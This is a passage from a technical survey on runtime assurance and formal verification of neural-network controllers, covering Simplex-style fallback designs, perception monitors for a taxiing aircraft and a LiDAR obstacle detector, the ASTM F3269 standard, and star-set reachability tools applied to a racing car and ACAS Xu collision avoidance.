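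Continuing disturbances are a greater problem. In another test, the researchers let each component of a robot's velocity change by up to 0.02 at every step. In the worst case, these changes could bring a robot from full speed to a halt within 100 steps (30 s) and then send it back towards the others. No plan that ends with zero acceleration is permanently safe under such disturbances. One solution, which Sheikhi and colleagues suggest for other reasons, is to end the plan in a small region where engineers have proved a simple controller stable. The fallback can then remain unproved, but the design again needs some offline proof.

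Computing the reachable sets for seven robots took about 1.5 ms with measurement errors and 2 ms with disturbances. That is less than 1 per cent of the control period, but the robots' motion follows simple linear equations. The F-16 simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time for a single aircraft. If a computer simulates the aircraft one after another, a 30-second plan takes 1.6 s for three aircraft and 8.2 s for 15. The control period is 2 s, so the 15-aircraft system would need a faster program or several processors in parallel. A late result isn't dangerous, because the aircraft continue with the stored plan. But if the check is always late, they will circle forever, and Sheikhi and colleagues say that the design doesn't suit systems with frequent timeouts.

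### When the check is only probably right

A statistical check, such as a sample of simulations or a learned estimate of the risk, might save time, but it is risky when a controller can try again after a rejection. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) show why in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. Suppose the check wrongly accepts 5 per cent of unsafe commands. If every available command is unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes in k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 40 per cent for ten attempts and 92 per cent for 50.

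Command blending also involves repeated attempts, since a 16-robot team may need 16 more checks after its first plan fails. With a true over-approximation, repeated attempts are harmless because no unsafe plan can pass. A statistical check must limit the chance that there is any unsafe command it would accept at that moment. Wan and colleagues prove that this is exactly the condition under which the risk of carrying out an unsafe command doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its proposals.

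They also prove a limit on how accurate any check can be. Suppose a command is safe in one state and unsafe in another, and the sensors cannot distinguish the two. A module that accepts the command 90 per cent of the time in the safe state will accept it just as often in the unsafe one. In general, if α is the probability of a wrong acceptance, β the probability of a needless rejection and δ a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the sensor data distinguish the states, then α + β + δ ≥ 1. Better computation can't reduce α + β below 1 − δ, so going lower requires better sensors or more measurements.

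### A recoverable region that grows

Black-Box Simplex replaces its plan in almost every period and doesn't reuse old checks. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a system that keeps the results it has proved. The system starts with a classic fallback verified for a small recoverable region, then enlarges that region as it runs.

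When the advanced controller's command would take the plant outside the region, the module computes where the fallback would take the plant from there. It starts from a box around the predicted state, so that one proof covers many states. If every computed state is safe, and the plant either returns to the region or never leaves the computed states under the fallback, the module adds these states to the region. The next time the advanced controller takes the plant there, no new proof is necessary.

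If the proof fails, the module can try to repair the fallback. It searches for a patch, a short sequence of commands that brings the system back to the known region, and checks it using reachability analysis. A patch resembles a Black-Box Simplex plan but becomes a permanent part of the fallback.

Maderbacher and colleagues illustrate this with a quantity x that rises by 2 or falls by 1 in each period and must stay between −3 and 8. The initial region runs from −1 to 2. When the advanced controller tries to raise x to 4, the module proves that the fallback would bring x back down, so it extends the region to 4. At 6, however, the fallback would let x rise past 8. The module finds the patch "down, down", which brings x back to 4, and extends the region to 6. Another repair extends it to 8.

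The method also covers some requirements with deadlines. In the first case study, two connected water tanks must never fill above 0.8 m, and if the level in the right tank falls below 0.12 m, it must rise to 0.3 m within 30 time units. Maderbacher and colleagues say they know of no earlier Simplex work on requirements beyond keeping the plant out of unsafe states. But *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) had already described a Simplex system that ensures a rover visits a list of targets within a given time.

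They tested the tanks for 500 control periods with three deliberately crude advanced controllers. One never added water, so the fallback had to intervene shortly before each deadline. Another added water constantly until the tanks were nearly full, and then control switched rapidly between it and the fallback. The third chose its inflow at random. The module generally needed fewer new proofs over time, but the overrides continued because a larger region removes only those that the requirements don't make necessary.

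### Learning the racetrack

The second case study uses a simulated racing car on simplified versions of the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The car must stay on the track and may spend at most 2 time units on the kerbs, which take up the outer 10 per cent on each side. The advanced controller follows either the middle of the track or an optimised racing line. The fallback drives to the middle, turns parallel to the track and stops.

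Most of the new proofs came in the first lap. Each later lap needed about 40, because the car never repeated its path exactly. Maderbacher and colleagues expect laps to eventually need no new proofs, but that hadn't happened after ten laps.

A larger starting box led to fewer proofs but more overrides. Over 15,000 control periods (7.5 laps) with no initial region, the smallest box led to 2,945 extensions and 123 overrides, while a box four times as wide in each direction led to 803 extensions and 268 overrides. A larger box covers more states if its proof succeeds, but it is more likely to include a state from which the proof fails.

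On a desktop computer, computing the initial region took about 20 minutes. A routine check took about 10 ms, and a new proof took less than a second. That delay is acceptable in a simulator, but a moving car may not have that long. Maderbacher and colleagues therefore suggest that the car use its fallback while the proof runs in the background, or that engineers run the proofs later. The car would then be slow on its first laps and faster once it had proofs for its usual path.

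Repair took much longer. In this test, the initial fallback covered only cars near the middle of the track that were pointing along it, and it could only tell the car to stop. The module searched for patches that turned the car to one heading and then another. Ten simulated laps took four hours at Spielberg and 18 hours at Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend repairing the fallback in a simulator before the car is used.

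The guarantee also depends on a very simple model in which the car can change speed instantly. A car anywhere on the track except the kerbs could therefore satisfy the requirements forever by stopping. A model with realistic braking would need speed as another variable, and the module would have to prove each part of the track safe for a range of speeds.

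## When the learned part is perception: a taxiing aircraft and an obstacle detector

The decision modules described so far check commands using the machine's state and the positions of obstacles, which they assume are correct or off by only a small error. On many vehicles, however, a neural network supplies this information, and when the network is wrong, a command that is safe for the reported state can still cause a crash.

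In the switching rule Reach(x, u, [0, T]) ⊆ R, perception supplies the state x and helps determine R, because whether a state is recoverable depends on where the obstacles are. Suppose the car from the wall example is moving at 1.5 m/s towards a box 0.6 m away, but its perception network detects no obstacle within 10 m. The decision module accepts full throttle, which would be safe if the road were clear, and keeps accepting it until the car hits the box. A better fallback would not help, because the module never switches to it.

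A margin can allow for an error in distance, as the larger boxes did for the F1/10 car's uncertain position, but it can't allow for an obstacle that is missing from the data. The system therefore needs a second source of information about whatever the network might get wrong.

### A camera network that steers a taxiing aircraft

*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes such a system, which Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft systems, and his colleagues built for a taxiing aircraft. A neural network estimates the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images, and the steering follows this estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the aircraft can leave the pavement even if the steering works perfectly.

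The monitors don't examine the network's calculations. Three of them estimate the aircraft's cross-track error, its sideways distance from the centreline, by conventional methods. The system intervenes if that distance becomes too large, whatever the cause. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four monitors:

| Monitor | Method | Use |
|---|---|---|
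| GPS | Adds up the velocity measured by GPS | Preferred estimate |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline by detecting edges and patterns | When GPS is missing or less accurate; also resets the GPS position |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When neither of the others is available |
| Confidence | Compares the network's input with its training data | To allow recovery after an intervention |

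Adding up measurements also adds up their errors. If the GPS velocity has a constant sideways error of 0.05 m/s, the position estimate is wrong by 0.5 m after ten seconds and 3 m after a minute. An inertial estimate with a constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² is also wrong by 0.5 m after ten seconds, but by 18 m after a minute. This is why the inertial monitor comes last and starts from the best estimate that the GPS or vision monitor can provide.

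The fallback controls the aircraft's speed but not its steering. It commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt, based on its current cross-track error and where it would come to rest if it braked. For example, an aircraft that brakes at 2 m/s² from 10 m/s needs 25 m to stop. If it is heading 3 degrees away from the centreline, it will move another 1.3 m sideways over that distance. At 5 m/s, both figures are a quarter as large. Slowing down therefore reduces the danger and gives the network's estimate time to improve. It also avoids unnecessary stops on a runway, where a stationary aircraft may be in another's way.

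Cofer's team used formal specifications to generate the software that selects a monitor and issues the speed commands, along with a proof that the software meets those specifications. The proof covers the selection logic but not the accuracy of the position estimates.

To test the design, they deliberately trained networks badly. One learned only from morning images and then had to steer at 16:00, when the light and shadows were different. Another learned only from afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to Assured Autonomy, the American defence research programme that helped fund it. Cofer describes individual demonstrations without giving distances, failure rates or the number of runs, so they show that the mechanism works but not how reliably.

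The monitors are also less independent than the table suggests. The vision monitor needs camera images, so glare could cause errors in both it and the network at once, and a wrong vision estimate could then reset the GPS position to the wrong place. All three position monitors check only where the aircraft is, so none of them would detect a baggage truck on the centreline.

### What the aviation standard requires

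Cofer's design follows F3269, a standard from the international standards organisation ASTM for aircraft functions that cannot pass normal software certification. To certify critical software, engineers must show that the code does what its requirements state and nothing else. Cofer points out that nothing in a neural network's code traces back to a requirement, so the usual evidence does not exist. The current edition of F3269 is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021).

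The standard lets designers leave the advanced controller unproven, but they must develop everything around it to the level of rigour set by a safety assessment. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped to revise the standard, explain in *ASTM F3269* that this level depends on what the unproven function does. If the network's job is safety-critical, the monitor, the switch and the fallback must all meet the strictest level.

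The designer must also establish coverage, meaning that every condition in which the network will operate has a monitor that can detect the network's misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer must add one or prohibit operation in that condition. For example, if snow hides the taxiway centreline and GPS is unavailable, only the inertial monitor is left. With the errors assumed above, its position estimate could be off by 18 m after a minute. Many taxiways are narrower than that, so the aircraft would have to stop well before then.

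As with the car and the wall, the switching threshold must be some way inside the limits of safe operation. If the aircraft exceeds those limits, ASTM counts this as a failure of the runtime assurance system, even if the network caused it.

The monitor depends on a correct state, so the standard requires a component called the input manager to check data from unverified sources before the monitor uses it. The input manager checks that independently measured quantities agree with a known model of how they behave. For instance, if an aircraft's GPS position jumps 40 m in a second while its wheel speed is 10 m/s, at least one measurement must be wrong. But this check would not reveal that the detector had missed a truck, because an empty taxiway is consistent with every measurement of the aircraft's own motion.

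ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), the edition that Cofer used, also treats conservatism as a safety matter. It warns that false alarms undermine users' confidence and that repeated overrides in a single mission may indicate that the unproven function is not working properly. By that criterion, the learned controllers on the real F1/10 car were not ready for use, because they drove for at most about a quarter of the time.

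Following the standard is not enough to certify an aircraft. The 2021 edition notes that when ASTM developed it, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such functions.

### A system already in service

The first worked example in the 2021 edition is a ground collision avoidance system. The best-known such system is Auto GCAS, which pulled the unconscious student's F-16 out of its dive in 2016. Hobbs and colleagues write that it had been on F-16s since autumn 2014. Auto GCAS therefore has a record in service, whereas the groups of F-16s that used Black-Box Simplex were simulated.

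Auto GCAS overrides a pilot, not a neural network. It monitors whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and takes over if it is, without judging how well the pilot is flying. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* sets out the steps for systems of this kind. The computer predicts the aircraft's possible escape paths, predicts the future threat, and decides whether the aircraft needs to evade.

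The 2016 incident shows why the system must act rather than only warn. The jet was descending at more than 900 feet a second. A recorded voice called "altitude" just above 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000, about three seconds later. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, told the student three times to recover. The student could not respond, and the system took over at about the time of the instructor's third call.

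This is good evidence that an automatic override can work on a crewed military aircraft, though one rescue isn't enough to estimate how often the system fails. It is weaker evidence that an override can work with a neural network controller. Pilots rarely fly towards the ground, so the system rarely has to intervene, whereas a poorly trained network might approach the switching threshold many times an hour. Perception is also easier for the aircraft because the ground doesn't move and can be mapped before the flight, while a road vehicle has to detect obstacles as it drives.

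### A detector with a known range

Cofer asks in his slides whether engineers can always find monitors that are simpler to verify than the network. They can for centreline tracking, because GPS gives the aircraft's position without a camera. But GPS can't check an obstacle detector in the same way, because it doesn't give the position of an obstacle such as a pallet that has just fallen onto the road.

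Perception Simplex, a design that Ayoosh Bansal, Sha and others published in 2024, solves this problem for one limited task. The car's learned software handles perception and driving as usual. A separate safety layer looks for obstacles with a conventional geometric algorithm that processes LiDAR measurements. The algorithm doesn't identify what an obstacle is, only that something is there. In return, it has a proven range. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, give the condition under which it is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x:

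y ≥ kx + b.

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. The farther away an obstacle is, the taller it must be for detection to be certain.

Suppose k = 0.02 and b = 0.2 m. The detector is then certain to find an obstacle 0.8 m high once it is within 30 m. Suppose also that the LiDAR scans twice a second and the brakes decelerate the car at 5 m/s². The obstacle may come within range just after a scan, so the car can travel for another half second before the safety layer detects it. The car must be able to cover that distance and then stop within 30 m:

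0.5v + v²/10 ≤ 30.

This gives a maximum safe speed of 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. For an obstacle 0.4 m high, detection is guaranteed only within 10 m, and the maximum safe speed falls to 7.8 m/s. With these constants, no speed is guaranteed to be safe for an obstacle less than 0.2 m high. A claim that such a car avoids collisions is therefore incomplete unless it states the height of the smallest obstacle it covers.

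If the safety layer detects a critical obstacle that the learned software has missed, it brakes the car to a stop. The guarantee covers only missed obstacles and assumes that the LiDAR works, the brakes respond and the obstacles stand still. Bansal and colleagues note that the guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, and conclude that it applies to motorways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. That conclusion seems too broad, because a vehicle that cuts in from the next lane can appear inside the car's stopping distance.

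The design is also very conservative. The safety layer has no information about lanes, so it may make an emergency stop for a parked car beside the road.

### Letting the two layers exchange information

Synergistic Simplex reduces these stops by letting the layers exchange information in both directions.

The safety layer can help the learned software correct a rejected command by sending back the constraint that the command violated, such as the position of a missed obstacle, and requesting a new command. If the new command passes the safety check, the car carries it out and can, for example, change lanes instead of stopping. Otherwise the safety layer brakes. As with command blending, a second attempt is harmless if the check never accepts an unsafe command, but the stopping distance has to include how far the car travels while it waits for the new command.

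Bansal and colleagues prove that every command the car carries out satisfies the safety constraints. This keeps the car safe over time only if the constraints also require the next state to be recoverable. They assume this for the braking command but don't state it for the learned software's commands, which leaves a gap like the one in the F1/10 car's decision module.

In the other direction, the learned software sends the lane positions to the safety layer. The safety layer still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but it only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and does not respond to anything farther away.

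Bansal and colleagues tested the lane information in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a learned driving system called TransFuser++. To simulate a missed obstacle, they recorded the system's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each setting ten times, always in clear daylight without traffic. A run ended if the car made an emergency stop.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time when completed |
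|---|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| With lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The safety layer prevented every collision in the first test, but it stopped the car each time. In the second test, the obstacle was never in the way, so no system hit it. Lane information raised the number of completed routes from one to seven, which is unlikely to be chance. Bansal and colleagues write that the improved system braked only in rare cases, when the lane estimate placed part of the obstacle in the car's lane. But three runs in ten did not reach the end of the route. The completed runs took 44 per cent longer than with the learned software alone, which drove faster than the proven safe speed.

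TransFuser++ can't accept constraints from outside, so the researchers used a different simulator, nuPlan, to test the other direction, in which the safety layer sends constraints to the planner. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle that the planner had missed. They contrast this with the CARLA test, in which no car got past the obstacle in its lane. However, the two tests used different driving software, and the planner in nuPlan sometimes began to change lanes early enough on its own. There were no nuPlan runs without constraints from the safety layer, so it is unknown how much the constraints helped. No one has shown both directions working in one car.

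### Whether the safety layer is still independent

The original guarantee was convincing because the safety layer used nothing from the learned software. A safety layer that uses lane boundaries from a neural network is no longer independent of that software. Safety certification standards prohibit a safety layer from relying on such information, but Bansal and colleagues argue for an exception.

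They draw a graph in which an arrow from one function to another means that a fault in the first can cause a fault in the second. The safety layer may use a learned function only if no path of arrows connects it to the learned obstacle detector in either direction. This rule allows lane detection but excludes image preprocessing that feeds the obstacle detector, because one preprocessing fault could both disable the learned detector and mislead the safety layer.

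Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads to a failure through the planner, f₂ the same probability for a missed obstacle, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault also misleads the safety layer. If the lanes are correct and the learned software misses an obstacle, the probability of failure is zero with or without the exchange. This is the sense in which the guarantee survives. If both functions are faulty, the probabilities are

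- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ for the learned software alone,
- f₁ for Perception Simplex, and
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ for Synergistic Simplex.

With f₁ = 0.1, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5, for example, these are 82, 10 and 46 per cent. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge the added risk, which they call marginal, and exclude it from the guarantee. They compare lane detection to the brakes, which every Simplex car depends on, and argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway because it may drift into oncoming traffic.

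The comparison with brakes is imperfect because a car cannot stop without brakes, whereas Perception Simplex could stop for an obstacle without knowing the lanes. Suppose the learned software misses a stationary car in the lane ahead and, for two seconds, also places the lane boundary a metre too far to one side. On a straight road, such a brief lane error might not take the car out of its lane. Perception Simplex would brake for the stationary car, but Synergistic Simplex might assign it to the next lane, release the throttle and hit it. The exchange therefore makes protection against missed obstacles depend on a second learned function.

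How much this matters depends on how often the two functions fail together. If each fails in one scene in 1,000 and the failures are unrelated, both fail in one scene in a million. If half of the missed obstacles come from a cause that also disrupts lane detection, such as low sun, both fail in one scene in 2,000, which is 500 times as often.

The graph rule allows such shared causes. It forbids a path between lane detection and obstacle detection, but both may depend on the same earlier function. A fault in that function can then reach the safety layer through the lane detector, even though the rule prohibits the safety layer from using the function directly. This is a practical concern with TransFuser++, a single end-to-end system that produces both outputs from the same camera and LiDAR data. Bansal and colleagues state that the two outputs are independent in this system, but outputs that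 are independent in their sense can still fail at the same time.

A stricter rule would require the two functions to share no source of faults, which is hard to achieve inside one network. Another option is to treat the lane boundaries as F3269 treats unverified data and check them against an independent source, such as a road map combined with GPS. The safety layer would ignore an obstacle only when both sources placed it outside the car's lane, and would otherwise brake as before. The simulations could not show whether this check is necessary, because Bansal and colleagues assumed correct lane detection in every scenario.

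## Proving the network before deployment: a racing car and aircraft collision avoidance

Runtime assurance limits the harm a network can do without proving the network safe. The alternative is to prove before deployment that the network controls the machine safely. The machine would then need no fallback, and false alarms would not reduce its performance. But a network can receive too many inputs for engineers to test them all, so they have to follow whole sets of inputs through its calculations, much as the pendulum's decision module followed sets of states through time.

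Two tools for proving a network before deployment come from researchers who had developed real-time reachability for the pendulum. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the tool of that name, which Taylor Johnson's group at Vanderbilt develops, and *nnenum* (Bak, 2021) presented Bak's own tool. Both tools rely on star sets.

### Following a set through a network

A star set has a centre c, basis vectors v₁ to v_m, and linear constraints on the coefficients α₁ to α_m. It contains every point

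x = c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m, where Cα ≤ d.

For example, if the centre is (0, 0), the basis vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each coefficient lies between −1 and 1, the star is a square. The extra constraint α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1 cuts off one corner.

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and applies an activation function to each entry of the result. When the input set is a star, the multiplication and addition change its centre c to Wc + b and each basis vector v to Wv, and leave its constraints the same. In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues chose stars largely because this step takes so little computation.

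The activation function is the hard part. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a neuron's input ranges from −1 to 2. As a star, this range has centre 0, one basis vector of length 1, and the constraint −1 ≤ α ≤ 2. ReLU treats the two sides of zero differently, so the tool splits the star there:

- For α between 0 and 2, the output equals α and ranges from 0 to 2.
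- For α between −1 and 0, the basis vector shrinks to zero and the output is always 0.

Other neurons in the layer usually depend on the same α, so the tool can't merge the two stars without losing information. It passes both on, and the next neuron may split each of them again. A network with N neurons could end up with 2^N stars, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

The actual number of stars is usually much smaller, because many neurons receive only positive or only negative inputs from a given star and so don't split it. For one 300-neuron network, Tran and colleagues obtained 421 stars. The calculation took 790 s on one processor core and 80 s on ten. When they tested a property that the network violates, 60 of the stars contained forbidden outputs. Each star keeps its constraints on the original inputs, so in about one second they could work out every input that causes a violation.

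A tool can also avoid splitting by over-approximating each neuron. In the example, it treats the output y as a new variable with three constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ 2(x + 1)/3.

These constraints form a triangle when plotted against the input x, with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). The triangle contains every correct pair of input and output, but also impossible ones, such as an output of 0.6 for an input of 0. Tools based on zonotopes use a parallelogram with twice the area. Both methods keep a single set throughout, and their errors accumulate from layer to layer.

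Tran, Yang and colleagues compared the methods on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system with 45 networks. These networks later served as the fallback for groups of F-16s. The researchers checked whether a network commands a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

| Method | Networks proved | Networks disproved | Undecided | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 2 | 0 | 43 | 3 s |
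| Stars with triangles | 29 | 0 | 16 | 52 s |
| Stars with splitting | 42 | 3 | 0 | 1,371 s |

Neither splitting nor over-approximation is always best, so nnenum combines them. It tries an over-approximation first and splits neurons only where the result is inconclusive. According to the slides *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, the difficulty is choosing when to use each. Bak and Johnson also worked together on *Verification of Piecewise Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021), which adds a quick zonotope calculation to the star method. The paper reports running times 20 to 1,400 times shorter than those of Reluplex, an earlier exact tool.

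The number of inputs matters as well as the number of neurons. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, while a network that reads handwritten digits may have 784, one for each pixel. For a digit network with only 140 neurons, the exact star method ran out of memory once each pixel could change by more than 0.0058. For networks with 250 neurons or more, it exceeded a one-hour limit. The triangle method produced results for networks with up to 4,000 neurons.

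### Adding the physical system

All these properties are open-loop, meaning they concern a single run of the network. A proof that the network commands a turn does not show that the turn prevents a collision. Closed-loop verification also accounts for the machine's motion. For each control period, the tool takes a set of possible states, computes the set of commands the network could give, and uses the physical model to find the next set of states.

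The tool has to keep track of which command goes with which state. Suppose a machine's distance x from its target starts between −1 and 1, and the network commands a change of −0.5x in each period. The distance then halves every period. A tool that ignores the link between distance and command would combine any distance with any change between −0.5 and 0.5, so its computed range would grow to between −1.5 and 1.5 after one period. After ten periods, that range would extend to nearly 58 on either side of the target, although the true distance is at most 0.001.

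A star avoids this because the state and the command depend on the same coefficients. In *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019) used stars to find all the starting conditions from which a learned emergency braking system is safe. An earlier method based on polyhedra could not prove the system safe.

A closed-loop proof also depends on the physical model. Tran and colleagues tested NNV on a learned cruise control with five layers of 20 neurons. The controlled car is travelling at about 30 m/s when the car in front brakes hard. The controlled car has to keep a gap of at least 10 m plus the distance it covers in 1.4 s. With a linear model of the cars' motion, NNV proved that the gap stays large enough for five seconds if the leading car starts at 27 m/s or more. It found violations at lower starting speeds. Each case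 took between 9 and 20 s.

The researchers then added a small friction term. Each case now took about five minutes, and NNV found violations in all of them, including those it had proved safe without friction. Tran and colleagues attribute this to the network's training, which used the linear model. At 30 m/s, friction slows a car by only about 0.045 m/s². Friction alone should not shorten the gap, because the following car starts at least as fast as the leading one and is therefore slowed at least as much. The network's response to slightly different inputs is a more likely cause, but the researchers did not isolate it.

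### A racing car with a proof

In *Case Study* (2019), Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania attempted a closed-loop proof for an F1/10 car. The track was a square loop of corridors with right-angled turns, and a constant throttle gave the car a top speed of about 2.4 m/s. Ten times a second, a network took LiDAR distances as input and output a steering angle of up to 15 degrees either way. Musau and colleagues used the same bicycle model of the car's motion in their Simplex experiments on an F1/10 car, published three years later.

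Because the network receives distances rather than the car's position, the proof also needs a model of what the LiDAR would measure from every position. A ray that meets a wall at an angle φ from the perpendicular has length d / cos φ, where d is the car's distance from the wall. The length of a ray nearly parallel to the wall therefore changes sharply with the car's heading. If the car is 0.75 m from the wall, a ray at 80 degrees from the perpendicular is 4.32 m long and one at 81 degrees is 4.79 m long, so one degree of uncertainty in the heading changes the reading by almost half a metre.

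Near a corner, the same uncertainty can leave up to four walls that a ray might hit. The tool has to analyze each possibility separately, and the number of possibilities can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

The team used Verisig, a tool that converts a network into a hybrid system. Their networks used the smooth activation function tanh instead of ReLU. For any input x, the function y(t) = tanh(tx) satisfies

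dy/dt = x(1 − y²), y(0) = 0.

Integrating this equation from t = 0 to t = 1 turns the neuron's input x into its output tanh(x). Each neuron can therefore be treated as another differential equation, so Flow*, the reachability tool for nonlinear systems, can analyse the network together with the car.

The property was that the car stays at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 s, from any starting point within a 20 cm range in the middle of the corridor. In that time the car reaches top speed, takes one corner and gets about halfway along the next corridor. To keep the over-approximation small, the researchers divided the starting range into strips and made a separate proof for each. The strips were 0.5 cm wide, or narrower where the proof failed at that width.

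The researchers trained 16 networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons. A full LiDAR scan has 1,081 rays, but these networks used 21, 41 or 61. The researchers proved seven of the 12 networks with 21 rays safe. For one of the two networks with 41 rays, they covered 98 of 100 strips. The tool could not finish verifying either of the two networks with 61 rays.

For the 21-ray networks, each strip took 1 to 2.5 hours on average. A complete proof needed 40 or 100 strips, so it took 42 to 115 hours of processor time to cover 7 s of driving. The 41-ray network took 324 hours. The strips could run in parallel on an 80-core machine. About a tenth of the time was spent on the network, and most of it was spent on the car's motion and the LiDAR model.

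The proof also covers only one corner. The car starts below top speed and finishes at top speed, so the proof does not automatically apply to the next corner. To cover a whole lap, the researchers would have to show that every state the car could be in at the end of one corner is among the starting states the proof covers for the next.

### Why the proved car crashed

Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car in a corridor with the dimensions used in the proof. Metal and other shiny surfaces sometimes deflected the LiDAR's rays, so the scan showed a gap where there was a wall. The team made ten runs with each of the 12 networks that used 21 rays, first with most of the reflective surfaces covered and then in the unmodified corridor. The table counts the runs without a crash, grouped by whether the proof had succeeded.

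| Networks | Surfaces covered | Unmodified corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Proved safe (7 networks) | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Not proved (5 networks) | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

One of the proved networks crashed in all ten runs in the unmodified corridor, and another crashed in eight. The proofs may still be correct, but they apply to a LiDAR that always measures the distance to the wall. When the researchers removed five rays near the corner in simulation, the network that had crashed every time was safe in only 24 per cent of runs. They tried to train a network that could cope with missing rays but failed.

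Ivanov and colleagues write that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the surfaces were covered. The proved networks were safe in 91 per cent of these runs and the unproved ones in 90 per cent. These figures show that the model was fairly accurate under those conditions, but not that the proved networks were safer. An unproved network isn't necessarily unsafe, because in most of these cases the tool ran out of time.

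The difficulty of a network's proof was a better guide to how safely it drove than the proof's success. The five networks proved with 0.5 cm strips were each safe in nine of ten runs in the unmodified corridor. Of the two that needed 0.2 cm strips, one was safe in no runs and the other in two. A network that needs narrow strips reacts strongly to small changes in its input, which would also make it vulnerable to missing rays. However, the two groups were trained with different algorithms, so the comparison can't separate the effect of this sensitivity from the effect of the training algorithm.

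*Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) returns to these scans and includes the faults in the LiDAR model by treating the reflections as adversarial noise. This makes the model more realistic, but the proof has to cover many more possible scans for each position.

### Working backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) asked whether aircraft avoid collisions when they follow the ACAS Xu networks' advice. Most earlier work on these networks had proved only open-loop properties, such as the rule about an intruder directly ahead.

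The assumed conditions are easier than those real aircraft would face. The intruder flies straight at constant speed. The aircraft with ACAS Xu also keeps a constant speed, follows each piece of advice at once, and turns at exactly 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The sensors make no errors. A safe system should at least work under these conditions.

An encounter begins when the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart and ends in a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 ft horizontally at the same altitude. Starting from every possible encounter would require an enormous number of cases, most of which never come near a collision. Bak and Tran therefore worked backwards:

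1. They divided all possible near collisions into small groups by the aircraft's relative position, speeds and heading, and by the last command.
2. For each group, they calculated exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. The equations are linear while the turning rate is fixed, so a matrix multiplication turns one star set into another.
3. They ran the networks on these earlier states and kept only the states in which a network would have given the required command.
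4. They repeated this second by second. If no states remained, no encounter could lead to that group of collisions. If the aircraft were more than 60,760 ft apart, they had found an unsafe encounter.

Step 3 would normally require analyzing the network over a whole set of states. Bak and Tran avoided this by rounding the state before it enters the network, for example to the nearest 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees. All states in the same grid cell then produce the same command, so running the network once gives the command for the whole cell. The method works for a network of any size or type because the tool only has to run it. The number of cells still grows quickly with the number of variables, so the method would not work for a network that reads camera images.

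A proof obtained this way applies to the system with rounding. An unsafe encounter may also result from the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed each one with the original networks. If the aircraft no longer came too close, they made the grid finer and tried again. They proved that this process must end in either a proof for the rounded system or an unsafe encounter for the original one.

### What the unsafe encounters show

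For the full range of speeds, Bak and Tran had 1,267,200 groups of near collisions to check. The search usually found an unsafe encounter for the original networks in less than a minute on a 128-processor server.

In one encounter, the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but its aircraft is flying slowly and the two still come too close. The network's response might satisfy an open-loop property, but it doesn't prevent the collision. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range or adding an instruction not to turn. In principle, even a slow aircraft has time to move out of the way. An intruder approaching head-on at 1,200 ft/s, the highest speed allowed, takes more than 45 s to arrive. In that time, an aircraft flying at 100 ft/s, the lowest speed allowed, and turning at 3 degrees per second could move more than 3,000 ft sideways.

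Another encounter is more worrying because the system creates the danger. An intruder is approaching from behind, and the aircraft is already moving out of its path when the network turns the aircraft back into it. Designers often judge such systems by counting near collisions in many simulations with and without the system. A system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

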